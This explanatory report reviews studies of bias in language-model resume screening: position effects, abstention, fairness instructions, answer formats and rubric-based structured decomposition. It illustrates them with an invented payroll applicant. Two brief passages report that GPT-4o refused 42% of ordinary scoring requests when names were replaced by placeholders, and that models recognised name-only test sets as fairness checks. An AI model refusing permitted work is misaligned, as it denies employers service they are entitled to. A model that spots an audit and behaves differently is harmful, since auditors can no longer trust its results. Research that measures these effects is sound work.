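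Castleman and colleagues consider their results similar across the three prompts, which is true of the averages but not of every model. For software engineers, average criterion validity was 87%, 86% and 81%, and the models declined to choose between equally qualified candidates in 76%, 69% and 80% of pairs. With the prompt that a person had rephrased, Gemma abstained far more often when candidates were equally qualified, but its criterion validity fell from 96% to 69%. It had become more reluctant to choose at all, so the rise in abstentions doesn't show that it got better at recognising equally qualified candidates.

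### Why small weights decide close cases

When an employer can offer only a few interviews, a tiny preference can decide which equally good candidates get them, as in the earlier example of ten tied applicants.

Gemini 2.0 Flash may give race or ethnicity a small weight that barely changes its scores but affects its choice between equally qualified candidates. At Malt, an Arabic name changed its scores by 0.001 points on average. In Castleman and colleagues' test, the same model compared equally qualified nurse practitioners, one Black and one White, and could abstain. It abstained in only 49% of pairs, chose the Black candidate in 37% and chose the White candidate in 14%. The two experiments cover different groups, jobs and languages, so they don't prove that the same small weight produced both results. But a near-zero average difference in scores doesn't guarantee that a model will treat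 groups evenly when it chooses between equally qualified candidates.

The effect of closeness is easy to calculate. Suppose a cue costs one of two candidates $w$ points. It reverses their order only if that candidate would otherwise have led by less than $w$. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, this happens in a share of pairs equal to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) - \frac{1}{2}$$

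where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The following estimates use the spread of scores at Malt, with one cue as strong as the degree and another as strong as the MIT name. The narrower spreads come from the published weights.

| Who competes | Standard deviation | Reversed by a 0.06-point cue | Reversed by a 0.28-point cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profiles | 1.3 | 1.3% | 6% |
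| Profiles with at least five years of experience | 0.73 | 2.3% | 11% |
| Profiles whose weights add up to the same total | 0.41 | 4% | 19% |

Competition for a few places increases the effect. Take developers with at least five years of experience, and suppose the client interviews the top half. An applicant who would have made the list loses the place 7% of the time because of the weaker cue and 30% of the time because of the stronger one. If the client interviews only the top 5%, those figures rise to 16% and 57%, because most of the people who make such a short list are only just above the cutoff. (Real scores at Malt stop at 9, so a bell curve is only an approximation at the top.)

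These are also the cases that people are likely to dispute. An applicant who met every requirement and lost to a near-equal has more reason to complain than one with a year of experience who lost to someone with five. The average weights at Malt are almost no help in judging such a complaint.

Random variation limits how much a cue such as gender affects selection. In Wang and colleagues' regression, being a woman raises a candidate's chance of selection from 50% to only 53% when the candidates are otherwise evenly matched.

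Close qualifications also explain part of the high flip rates that Chen and Xiao found when they rewrote resumes, since a fifth of their pairs were equally qualified. But even when one candidate has a clear lead, a low average weight and a high flip rate can both be correct, because a rewrite can raise some scores and lower others. Suppose it raises half of all scores by 0.5 points and lowers the other half by 0.5, at random. Its average weight is zero, but a candidate who led by 0.6 points falls behind whenever their own score drops and the rival's rises, which happens one time in four.

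Hoffmann and colleagues could use the scores they already have to check whether the degree's small weight hides opposing effects like these. They would only need to count how many of the twins scored differently and in which direction.

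## How the prompt and the form of the answer change the result

Most of the flip rates and weights so far come from one prompt and one form of answer, and changing either can change the result. Chat templates changed the flip rates that Chen and Xiao measured. Names and degrees mattered more when the model at Malt ranked profiles instead of scoring them. Roy and colleagues made the fullest comparison of answer forms by having four models judge the same resumes in six ways.

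### Six ways to ask about 210 resumes

The researchers took 14 job descriptions from India, in information technology, law, hospital administration, medicine and education. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline resume that met only the required qualifications. They then chose three required and three preferred qualifications. Removing one or more of the required ones gave seven new resumes, and adding one or more of the preferred ones gave another seven, for a total of 15 per job including the baseline. Four open-weight models judged every resume 20 times at a temperature of zero.

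Fifteen experts checked a sample of the edits and agreed with the intended order in 79.6% of 186 judgements, even though the forms highlighted the changed passages. The intended order is therefore somewhat open to dispute.

The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs the model's average answer moved in the right direction. Each cell gives the count for yes-or-no answers, then the 1-to-5 scale, then scores out of 100.

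| Model | One requirement removed | Three requirements removed | Three preferred qualifications added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1, 9, 12 | 5, 10, 13 | 2, 3, 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7, 13, 11 | 12, 14, 14 | 4, 10, 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0, 6, 11 | 2, 10, 14 | 0, 2, 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10, 11, 14 | 11, 13, 14 | 0, 4, 14 |

Scores out of 100 usually reflected the change best and yes-or-no answers worst, but a single missing requirement affected DeepSeek's answers more often on the 1-to-5 scale.

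The comparison slightly overstates how well the scores perform, because it counts any movement in the right direction, however small. If an edit had no effect and the scores only fluctuated, the average would still move the right way in about half the jobs, so Nemotron's nine out of 14 for added qualifications could easily be luck. The comparison also understates how well yes-or-no answers perform in the last column. A baseline resume that meets every requirement should already get a yes, so adding preferred qualifications can't improve the answer.

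Shortlisting decisions that stay the same after a resume loses required qualifications are harder to justify. When three requirements were removed, Nemotron shortlisted less often in only two of the 14 jobs. MiniMax's scores reflected changes to the backend engineer's resume that its shortlisting decisions did not. It shortlisted every version every time, although the average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three requirements were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred qualifications were added.

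Finer scores also reveal mistakes that a yes-or-no answer would hide. For the same engineering job, removing evidence of SQL, a database language, lowered the score from GPT-OSS by almost 20 points, while removing evidence of automated testing lowered it by less than four. With DeepSeek, removing evidence of automated testing raised the fitted score by about two points, although the job posting required that skill.

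Checking the qualifications one by one didn't solve the problem. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for removed requirements ranged from 26% (MiniMax) to 87% (DeepSeek). Some of the misses may be inferences, since a reader could reasonably assume that a backend engineer knows SQL. But MiniMax's overall score fell in 13 of 14 jobs after three removals, even though it often missed removals when checking item by item.

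Roy and colleagues also compared surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes with other surnames and found no significant overall difference. They list some large gaps in individual cases, such as a score of 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy" on the same weakened resume, but they picked these afterwards from many scores, and other cases went the opposite way.

### The same score means different things

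Each model gave both scores and yes-or-no answers, so the researchers could look for the score cutoff that best reproduced its shortlist. They judged each cutoff by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of shortlisted resumes that score at or above the cutoff and the share of rejected resumes that score below it.

| Model | Best cutoff | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
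| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

An employer who switched from DeepSeek to MiniMax and kept the cutoff at 73 would reject the baseline backend engineer, who meets every requirement and averages 72.0. The lower two cutoffs are probably imprecise, since MiniMax and Nemotron rejected so few resumes. Even so, a 20-point gap is far larger than most effects that audits attribute to a surface feature.

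### Which resume comes first

The order of the resumes is a surface feature that applicants don't control. When Roy and colleagues showed two resumes together, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. The researchers report that this happened "58% more" for Nemotron and "45% more" for DeepSeek, which could mean percentages or percentage points. If the stronger resume won 40% of the time in first place, 58% more would give it 63% in second place, while 58 points more would give it 98%. Both readings fit their report that these two models chose the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. They conclude that the weaker resume was then more likely to win, but that doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also call a tie.

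Rankings of four candidates showed the same pattern. The researchers tried all 24 orders, and the strongest resume did best when it was listed last and worse the closer it was to the top of the list.

Other models favour the CV they see first. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs from the same profession, one under a woman's name and one under a man's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time, so position moved the choice about twice as far from an even split as gender did. Twenty-one of the models favoured the first CV, and one favoured the second.

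Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This is much smaller than Rozado's effect but comparable to the largest demographic effect in the same rankings.

No single correction will work for every model when the direction varies like this. Software that lists applicants alphabetically or by time of arrival would turn a surname or an early application into an advantage with one model and a handicap with another. Asking in both orders is safer, but it can reveal how little the model knows. Suppose the stronger resume wins 40% of the time in first place and 98% in second, with no ties and with independent answers. Both answers then favour the stronger resume in

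$$0.40 \times 0.98 \approx 39\%$$

of pairs and the weaker one in about 1%. In the remaining 60%, the two answers contradict each other. The consistent answers are nearly always right, but the employer has no answer for most pairs.

### Single scores and paired choices

Rozado also had the models rate each CV alone from 1 to 10. Women's names still scored higher, but the effect was negligible (0.09 standard deviations), and no single model showed a significant difference. Comparing CVs may make the models pay more attention to gender. Or the preference may have been equally small in both tests but, like the small weights described earlier, decided many close choices when the models compared CVs. Rozado's experiment can't show which explanation is right.

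Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question can reverse a bias in hiring. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal. On a scale of 1 to 5, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants, and the rankings showed no detectable difference between the two groups. None of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction.

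Rewording the instructions made no detectable difference either. The raw results suggested a shift of 0.32 points against Black applicants, but the two groups had different applications in that part of the experiment. When the researchers compared the same applications, the shift was 0.01.

### Company context and shorter job descriptions

An employer can also change the result by saying more or less about the job. Varshney and Ganuthula (2025), in *Signal or Noise*, had Claude, GPT and Gemini score applicants for an associate product manager job in India. They gave the models the job description alone, added a profile of a multinational or a startup, or cut the description to its essentials. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Claude, GPT and Gemini, in that order.

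| Information in the prompt | Ten copies of one resume | Ten different resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Job description only | 69.4, 50.5, 72.8 | 66.6, 64.3, 65.4 |
| With multinational profile | 66.5, 76.1, 76.7 | 67.5, 58.5, 73.5 |
| With startup profile | 73.3, 77.8, 73.6 | 61.9, 76.0, 63.6 |
| Shortened description | Not tested | 65.6, 82.9, 72.0 |

GPT's average rose from 64.3 to 82.9 when the description became shorter. Varshney and Ganuthula interpret this as optimism when information is missing. This is plausible because a resume can't fail a requirement that the prompt omits.

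The evidence is thin, however. The prompt asked for scores for ten resumes attached to one chat, so each average appears to come from a single answer. The statistical tests treat the ten scores as independent, but an unusually harsh or generous answer would shift all of them together. This seems to have happened with GPT, where the multinational profile raised the average by 25.6 points for the copied resume and lowered it by 5.8 for the varied ones. The published p-values also contain errors. For the startup profile with varied resumes, the paper gives a p-value of 0.344, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.03.

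Even a reliable rise of 18.6 points wouldn't show that surface features had gained influence. If every candidate gains equally, more of them pass a fixed cutoff but their order stays the same. A short job description could plausibly increase the influence of school names and employment gaps, because it gives the model fewer requirements to check. Testing that would take pairs of resumes that differ only in one of those features, judged under both descriptions.

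### Cultural markers in anonymised resumes

A resume without a name can still suggest the applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote nameless resumes for 100 jobs in Singapore and added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, another Tamil and cricket. Each job had 40 such versions, five for each combination of four ethnicities and two genders, plus a neutral resume without the section.

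Models could easily identify the intended groups from markers in the resumes. On a measure of accuracy for ethnicity, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 out of 1 with the markers and 0.13 without them. Models could identify ethnicity from language alone, but they relied on activities and hobbies to identify gender.

Eighteen models judged the resumes in two ways. In the direct comparison, the model compared each marked resume with the neutral one and could call a tie. In the shortlisting test, the model scored each resume separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group's resumes got the top score for a job. Resumes associated with Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally did best, and those of Malay and Indian applicants did worst.

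The researchers summarise the results with two measures, each running from 0 to 1. Disparity is the gap between the best- and worst-placed groups. Deviation is the distance from an ideal in which marked and neutral resumes win equally often or, in the shortlisting test, every group reaches the top score for every job.

| Test | Disparity, no reason | Disparity, with reason | Deviation, no reason | Deviation, with reason |
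|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.201 | 0.222 |
| Scoring and shortlisting | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.702 | 0.759 |

Shortlisting departs much further from its ideal than direct comparison does, but its ideal is far stricter. Suppose a model has no ethnic preference and gives each of the 41 resumes 80 points, except that each has a 10% chance of randomly getting 81. At least one resume will almost always get 81, so a group of five reaches the top score in only about 42% of jobs, and the deviation is 0.58 without any bias. In direct comparison, equally random preferences would cancel out and leave a deviation near zero. The disparities, which are about the same in both tests, are better evidence of how models treat different groups.

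Hobbies and activities might also indicate ability, so Tan and colleagues repeated the direct comparison with four models and changed only the line that listed languages. The Chinese-associated version won most often with all four, finishing 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points ahead of the version that won least often. None of the jobs required a language, though some employers in Singapore might find Mandarin useful.

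### Why a written reason may not restrain the judgement

In half of these tests, the model had to write two or three sentences of explanation before it answered. There is no sign that this improved the results overall, as an employer might hope it would. Average disparity and deviation rose slightly, as the table shows, but the rise is too small and uneven to count as harm. Disparity in direct comparison improved for nine models and worsened for nine, and none of the four measures moved consistently in one direction.

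A model writes its reason from the same resume that it is judging. If $r$ stands for a possible reason, the chance of a given score is

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{resume}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{resume}) \times P(\text{score} \mid r, \text{resume})$$

The cue is part of the resume, so it can affect both terms by changing which facts the model mentions and what score follows a given reason. A model might write "eight years of payroll work with filings in several states" for Dana Whitlock's resume without a gap, and "solid payroll experience, mostly with one employer" for the version with a gap. Both descriptions are accurate and neither mentions the gap, but the gap could have determined which one the model wrote.

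Asking for the reason after the score is even less effective. A model produces text in order, so the explanation can't change a score it has already given.

### Instructions to ignore a cue

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore the cue. No published experiment appears to test this for school names, employment gaps or layout, so the closest evidence comes from research on gender and race.

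Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 resumes to the standard Japanese format and had five models score them under men's and women's names. Resumes with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers then added an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The gap shrank by an estimated 0.023 points (95% interval from a 0.068 reduction to a 0.021 increase). The instruction did little on average, though the interval includes a reduction of about two fifths of the gap.

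Deleting the name removed almost the whole gap. This was inevitable because the two versions became identical, so the result shows only that the gap came from the name. Even at a temperature of zero, scores for these identical prompts differed in about 17% of cases, which provides a noise floor. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of requests.

Fairness instructions can increase a model's bias. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) tested several on Gemma and Llama models. In hiring, the instruction "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised measured racial bias by 137%, from 8.55 to about 20, and another wording raised it by 141%.

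More general instructions have also had little effect. Tan and colleagues told four smaller models that identical candidates should receive identical scores, and average disparity fell from 0.067 to 0.061. The earlier instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote a summary worked well with only one of three models.

These results are a reason to doubt that "ignore the university" would work, but they don't settle it. A school's name is a single line that a model could skip, while a gap is spread across several dates and affects the total experience. A direct test needs four scores per resume: with and without the cue, and with and without the instruction. The effect of the instruction is the difference between two differences:

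$$\big(s_{\text{cue, told}} - s_{\text{no cue, told}}\big) - \big(s_{\text{cue, untold}} - s_{\text{no cue, untold}}\big)$$

If a famous university adds five points without the instruction and two with it, the instruction changes the effect by −3 points. This change is harder to measure than a simple score difference because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. With a standard deviation of five points per score, as in the earlier example, estimating it to within one point takes nearly 400 resumes instead of 200.

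### Allowing a tie

A model that is allowed to rate two candidates as equal has less need to choose between them based on a school, a gap or a layout. But no study appears to have directly estimated how much allowing ties reduces the effect of these cues. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately left out a test without ties, arguing that any forced ranking of identical applications would be arbitrary.

The models tied every set of applications that differed only in a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the applications, the models never tied them all. A tie between two nearly identical applications may therefore show only that the model detected the similarity, and real applications are rarely that similar. When asked what the request was for, the models described the sets that differed only in a name as a check for fairness or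 bias 89% of the time.

The effect of a tie also depends on what the employer does next. When Castleman and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare equally qualified nurse practitioners, it abstained in 49% of pairs and chose the Black candidate in 37%. If the employer breaks the ties at random, the Black candidate gets 61.5% of the places on average. If the model had to choose and split the tied pairs in the same proportion as the pairs it had decided, the figure would be 73%. Nobody knows whether it would split them that way, but a direct test would show this.

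### Less sensitive or only coarser?

A change to the prompt can make a cue's effect look smaller without making the screener fairer. To check whether the screener is fairer, an auditor also needs to measure the effect of something that *should* change the score. Suppose an employment gap lowers the score by four points and a missing requirement lowers it by ten. The table uses invented numbers to show three possible changes.

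| Change | Cost of the gap | Cost of a missing requirement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Instruction that compresses all scores | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Instruction that works | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Removal of all dates | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both instructions halve the score penalty for an employment gap, but the one that compresses all scores leaves the candidates' ranking unchanged. In an audit that tested only gaps, the two would look equally effective.

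Switching to yes-or-no answers has a similar problem. If scores are spread evenly from 60 to 90 and the cutoff is 75, the gap changes the answer from yes to no for 13% of applicants and the missing requirement does so for 33%, so the ratio is still 0.4. If every applicant scores at least 85, neither changes any answers, as happened with MiniMax for the backend engineer. There, a school name or a gap could have lowered scores by 12 points without changing any answer, but so could three missing requirements.

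Vohra and Ravikiran ran a comparable check in their audit by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 places, they recovered 0.48, which shows that their rankings were fine enough to reveal a large effect. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, with an interval that included zero, so the audit could have missed a preference that small.

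## Rubrics and the separation of evidence from decision

An employer who doubts that a language model will ignore school names and employment gaps can instead give it a rubric that lists what to consider. The rubric's effect depends on how much judgement it leaves to the model.

For an overall score, the model gets the rubric in its prompt and returns a single number. In item-by-item judgement, the model scores each criterion and software adds up the scores. In structured decomposition, the model only copies facts from the resume into named fields, and fixed code turns them into a decision. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, also distinguishes analytic items, which measure how well a text meets a criterion, from atomic items, which record only whether it does.

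### One payroll job in three designs

Dana Whitlock's invented application can go through all three. The posting asks for a degree in accounting, three years of payroll work, and experience of filing payroll taxes in more than one state. For an overall score, the employer might write this prompt:

> Score this applicant for payroll specialist from 0 to 100. Give up to 20 points for education in accounting, 50 for payroll experience and 30 for filing payroll taxes in more than one state. Return only the total.

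The employer can't tell whether the model followed the point limits or where the famous university's five extra points came from.

Item-by-item judgement would show that. These scores are also invented:

| Criterion | Original | Famous university | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education in accounting (up to 20) | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Payroll experience (up to 50) | 39 | 40 | 33 |
| Multi-state tax filing (up to 30) | 24 | 25 | 22 |
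| Total | 78 | 83 | 70 |

The employer could at least argue about the three points the university adds for education. But the university also adds a point for payroll experience and another for tax filing, although the evidence for both is the same in every version. The model reads the whole resume when it scores each item, so a cue can affect scores on unrelated criteria. Atomic items leave less room for this. Whitlock meets all three requirements in every version, so the correct answer to every item is yes.

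For structured decomposition, the model fills in the degree subject, the dates of each payroll job and the number of states. Code then adds up the months and applies a rule:

```
if degree_subject == "accounting" and payroll_months >= 36 and states >= 2:
    decision = "interview"
else:
    decision = "reject"
```

| Field | Original | Famous university | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree subject | Accounting | Accounting | Accounting |
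| Months of payroll work | 96 | 96 | 84 |
| States | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | Interview | Interview | Interview |

The code never receives the university's name, and the gap leaves Whitlock far above 36 months. But a badly chosen field could let both cues affect the decision again. If the employer added an "education quality" field with the values "strong", "fair" and "weak", the model would be judging again, and a famous name could lead it to choose "strong" instead of "fair". A "career stability" field would create the same problem for employment gaps.

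A fixed rule can also make an extraction error more serious. If the software lost the Harlow Freight dates from a two-column resume, the code would count only the 33 months at Benning Dairy and reject Whitlock for being three months short. The two-column layout lowered the overall score by only four points. The code would also reject a degree worded as "accountancy" unless the model had to choose the subject from a fixed list.

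### ICE-Guard's test of structured decomposition

Basu and Chakraborty tested this design in the ten fields of their ICE-Guard benchmark. In their lending rule, which is typical, the model labels an applicant's credit as good, fair or poor, employment as stable or unstable, and debt relative to income as low, medium or high. The code then gives two points for good credit and one each for stable employment and low debt, and approves the loan if the total is at least two.

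They compared nine models' flip rates under this design with the rates when the same models decided freely. The tests swapped names, prestige or framing (the same facts in more positive or negative words).

| Model | Free decision | Structured decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
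| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The median reduction was 49%. In hiring, prestige swaps had flipped about one in nine free decisions. The flip rate for structured decisions was 0.0% for all three kinds of swap, with a 95% interval up to 1.1%. The hiring fields were years of experience, skills, education and role fit.

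The two columns come from different samples. Each model made free decisions on ten scenarios for each combination of field and cue, or about 300 in all. Under structured decomposition, the target was 50 scenarios per combination, and each model completed between 300 and 1,500 in all. The large drops for Kimi and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well beyond what chance would produce, but the smaller drops for Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral could easily be due to chance.

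The researchers also tried to repair the extraction prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5, after finding that the framing still affected two fields in its output. They report a cumulative 78% reduction in flips, but nearly all of it came from switching to structured decomposition. The repair reduced flips from five in 300 to four.

These figures don't measure whether the decisions were right. Hiring could have reached 0.0% because the fields recorded the evidence accurately, or because the rule was so lenient that almost every scenario passed by a wide margin.

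### Why GPT-5.2 and education got worse

GPT-5.2's flip rate rose by two thirds. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that the model extracted features inconsistently, but they didn't test this. The rise may also be partly due to chance, since a gap this large between samples of 300 and 1,500 would appear about 9% of the time even if the design made no difference.

In education, flip rates were higher under structured decomposition, and this result is harder to dismiss. In free decisions about admissions, framing flipped none of roughly 110 answers and prestige flipped one. Under structured decomposition, the pooled flip rates were 16.3% for framing and 12.2% for prestige. In finance, the rates fell, but both were still about 10%.

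Subjective fields are a likely cause. The education fields were grades, test scores, extracurricular activities and "program fit". A model can copy a grade, but it has to rate fit itself, and a more positive description of the same applicant can change that rating. The finance field "return potential" has the same weakness.

The code can then turn a small change in the model's judgment into a different decision. In the lending rule, moving an applicant's credit from "good" to "fair" lowers the score by two points, and the passing mark is two. This changes the decision in five of the six possible combinations of the other two fields. A model that decides without a fixed rule can treat an applicant between "good" and "fair" as borderline.

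Random variation in a single field could produce flip rates this high. Suppose a model labels an applicant's fit as "strong" in 90% of readings and the rule requires "strong". Two readings of the same text would then lead to different decisions in 18% of cases by the earlier noise-floor formula, even with no framing effect. Basu and Chakraborty report a noise floor of 5% but no separate one for structured decomposition, so the 16.3% may include a good deal of noise.

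Differences between the samples may also explain part of the change. The ten education scenarios used for free decisions may have been clear-cut, while the larger set included closer cases. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, appear to have supplied most of the structured answers. Running both designs on the same scenarios with the same models would show whether the samples contributed to the change.

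### Criteria that reward surface features

A rubric can also include surface features as criteria. *AutoScreen-FW* describes a screener for new graduates in Japan, where application forms include open-ended questions such as why the applicant wants to join the company. Six of the rubric's eight criteria concern how the answers are written: stating the conclusion first, focusing on a single selling point, writing concisely, avoiding grammatical errors and typos, and keeping to one style. The other two cover suitable evidence and concrete detail.

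The researchers took these criteria from career-advice materials because employers keep their own confidential. A screener that uses them therefore partly measures whether an applicant has read the same advice or used a chatbot that draws on it. Some of the criteria are defensible for jobs that involve writing. Japanese employers who hire for potential also look for communication skills, and a clear answer gives a little evidence of those, though putting the conclusion first is closer to a convention.

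The prompt combines two of the designs. The model scores content, structure and language from 0 to 10, then judges the resume as high or low quality "without relying on any fixed formula or threshold", so the three scores don't determine the verdict.

The researchers had no verdicts from employers, so they measured accuracy against three GPT models that used the same criteria. The three disagreed on 39% of the 1,655 resumes. At its best, the smaller open model Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-5.2 on 67% of resumes and with GPT-5.1 on 87%. Those figures can't show whether the criteria pick good employees, because all the models used the same ones.

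Vague criteria are a less obvious problem. An employer who writes "strong academic background" may mean relevant coursework, but a degree from a famous university fits the phrase at least as well.

| Vague criterion | Surface feature it can reward | Criterion that code can check |
|---|---|---|
| Strong academic background | Famous university | Degree in accounting |
| Steady career progression | No employment gap | At least 36 months of payroll work in total |
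| Up-to-date experience | No employment gap, however old | Payroll tax filing within the past 24 months |
| Professional presentation | Tidy layout and polished prose | None, unless the job involves such work |

Having a model write the rubric may make this worse. According to research that Chen and colleagues review, model-written rubrics tend to emphasise format and length and to miss requirements that people take for granted. In a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. In another test, carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. Neither test involved resumes, but an applicant can change a resume's format and length without becoming more qualified.

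### Order, labels and authorship

Even when the criteria in a rubric are well chosen, their order can change the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, from 1 to 5, and changed only the order of the criteria. A criterion's average score depended on its position in the list in 58 of 60 tests. The difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points for most models and reached 0.80 in the most extreme case.

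Putting the criteria in a fixed order treats every applicant alike, so the order doesn't by itself favour a famous university. But it could raise or lower scores for education relative to experience. Asking about each criterion in a separate request would avoid this.

The same researchers also changed the order of the score descriptions, for example by listing "Score 5" before "Score 1". Some models favoured the score listed first and others the score listed last. Each prompt had four candidate answers, and averaging the scores over ten orders instead of using only the usual order changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes are probably just broken ties, because whole-number scores often tie and averages rarely do. Even for the model with almost no position preference, averaging changed the top answer for 21% to 38% of prompts.

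Telling the model to ignore the order of the descriptions made almost no difference. Giving it a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the preference by about a third.

Changing how a rubric labels or orders its scores can also change the scores a model gives. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on general-purpose answers. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters E to A changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores, and listing the numbers in reverse changed 20% to 24%. Most changes were by a single point, and GPT-4o's agreement with human scores stayed about the same, so the new scores were not clearly worse. The paper gives no repeat scores for an unchanged prompt, so noise may account for some of the changes. If a resume screener uses a cutoff of 4, a one-point change can still keep an applicant from getting an interview.

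Rubrics don't eliminate self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge texts on yes-or-no items that a program could check, such as whether a text contains no commas. They counted how often a judge wrongly passed a text on an item it had failed. They divided each judge's error rate on its own texts by its error rate on texts from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

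On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it, at 1.08 and 1.30. On programming tasks, eight were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 still judged 97% of these items correctly, so its high ratio compares two small error rates. The ratio also may not reflect favouritism, because a model that wrote faulty code after misinterpreting a problem is likely to misinterpret it again when marking the answer.

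The bias was much weaker with rubrics than when judges compared two texts directly. Yes-or-no items are therefore a reasonable precaution against a preference for AI-polished prose in resumes. Style also matters less when a judge checks whether someone has filed payroll taxes in three states than when it rates the quality of a summary.

### Rubric measures in place of text embeddings

Some employers train a model on their own past decisions, which may have favoured certain applicants. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested whether a rubric can keep such a preference out of the model. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers.

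The researchers treated these scores as correct, then deliberately biased them by adding a random amount averaging $b$ points to men's scores and subtracting a similar amount from women's, with $b$ ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained some prediction models on ordinary text embeddings of the applications and others on a "rubric embedding". The rubric embedding lists 396 measures that officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and years of work in each sector. GPT-5-mini extracted these measures from the documents.

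To measure the bias that a model had learned, they made a male and a female version of each application and compared the predictions. In theory the difference is

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias at } b=0 \;+\; 2b \times \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how much the switch from the female to the male version raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. For text embeddings, $\Delta$ was 0.91 and the bias at $b=0$ was −0.64, so with $b$ at 2.5 the male version should gain

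$$-0.64 + 2 \times 2.5 \times 0.91 \approx 3.9 \text{ points.}$$

If the input contains no trace of gender, $\Delta$ is zero and the model can't learn the preference. The rubric measures contained little trace of gender. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time from text embeddings but only 61.7% from the rubric measures, compared with 50% by guessing.

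When the researchers selected the top 20% of applicants, the text-embedding model admitted almost no women at the largest bias. The rubric model showed virtually no bias in the paired test and chose the class with the highest original scores. It had some advantage in that comparison because its measures came from the officers' own scoring guide. The rubric model also did better in a similar test that used first-year grades instead of the officers' scores.

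The method protects only against features that the rubric leaves out. In another test, Isley and colleagues rewarded applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, which the rubric records. As the reward grew, the applicants selected by the rubric model had lower and lower original scores, eventually lower than those selected by the text-embedding model. The rubric also records the rank of applicants' previous institutions. The researchers didn't inject a preference for famous universities, but the result for majors suggests that the rubric model would have learned such a preference.

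### What a fixed rule leaves out

The payroll rule would reject someone with a mathematics degree, eleven years of payroll work and tax filings in nine states. A model that gave an overall score might well rank that person above Whitlock. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge this drawback and recommend structured decomposition mainly where the criteria are well defined.

An employer can add exceptions, such as accepting eight years of payroll work in place of the degree, but only for strengths that someone thought of in advance. Having a person review applicants who narrowly fail covers more cases, although that person may also be impressed by a famous university. The rule doesn't rank the people who pass, either, so an employer who can't interview all of them needs a lottery or a second set of criteria.

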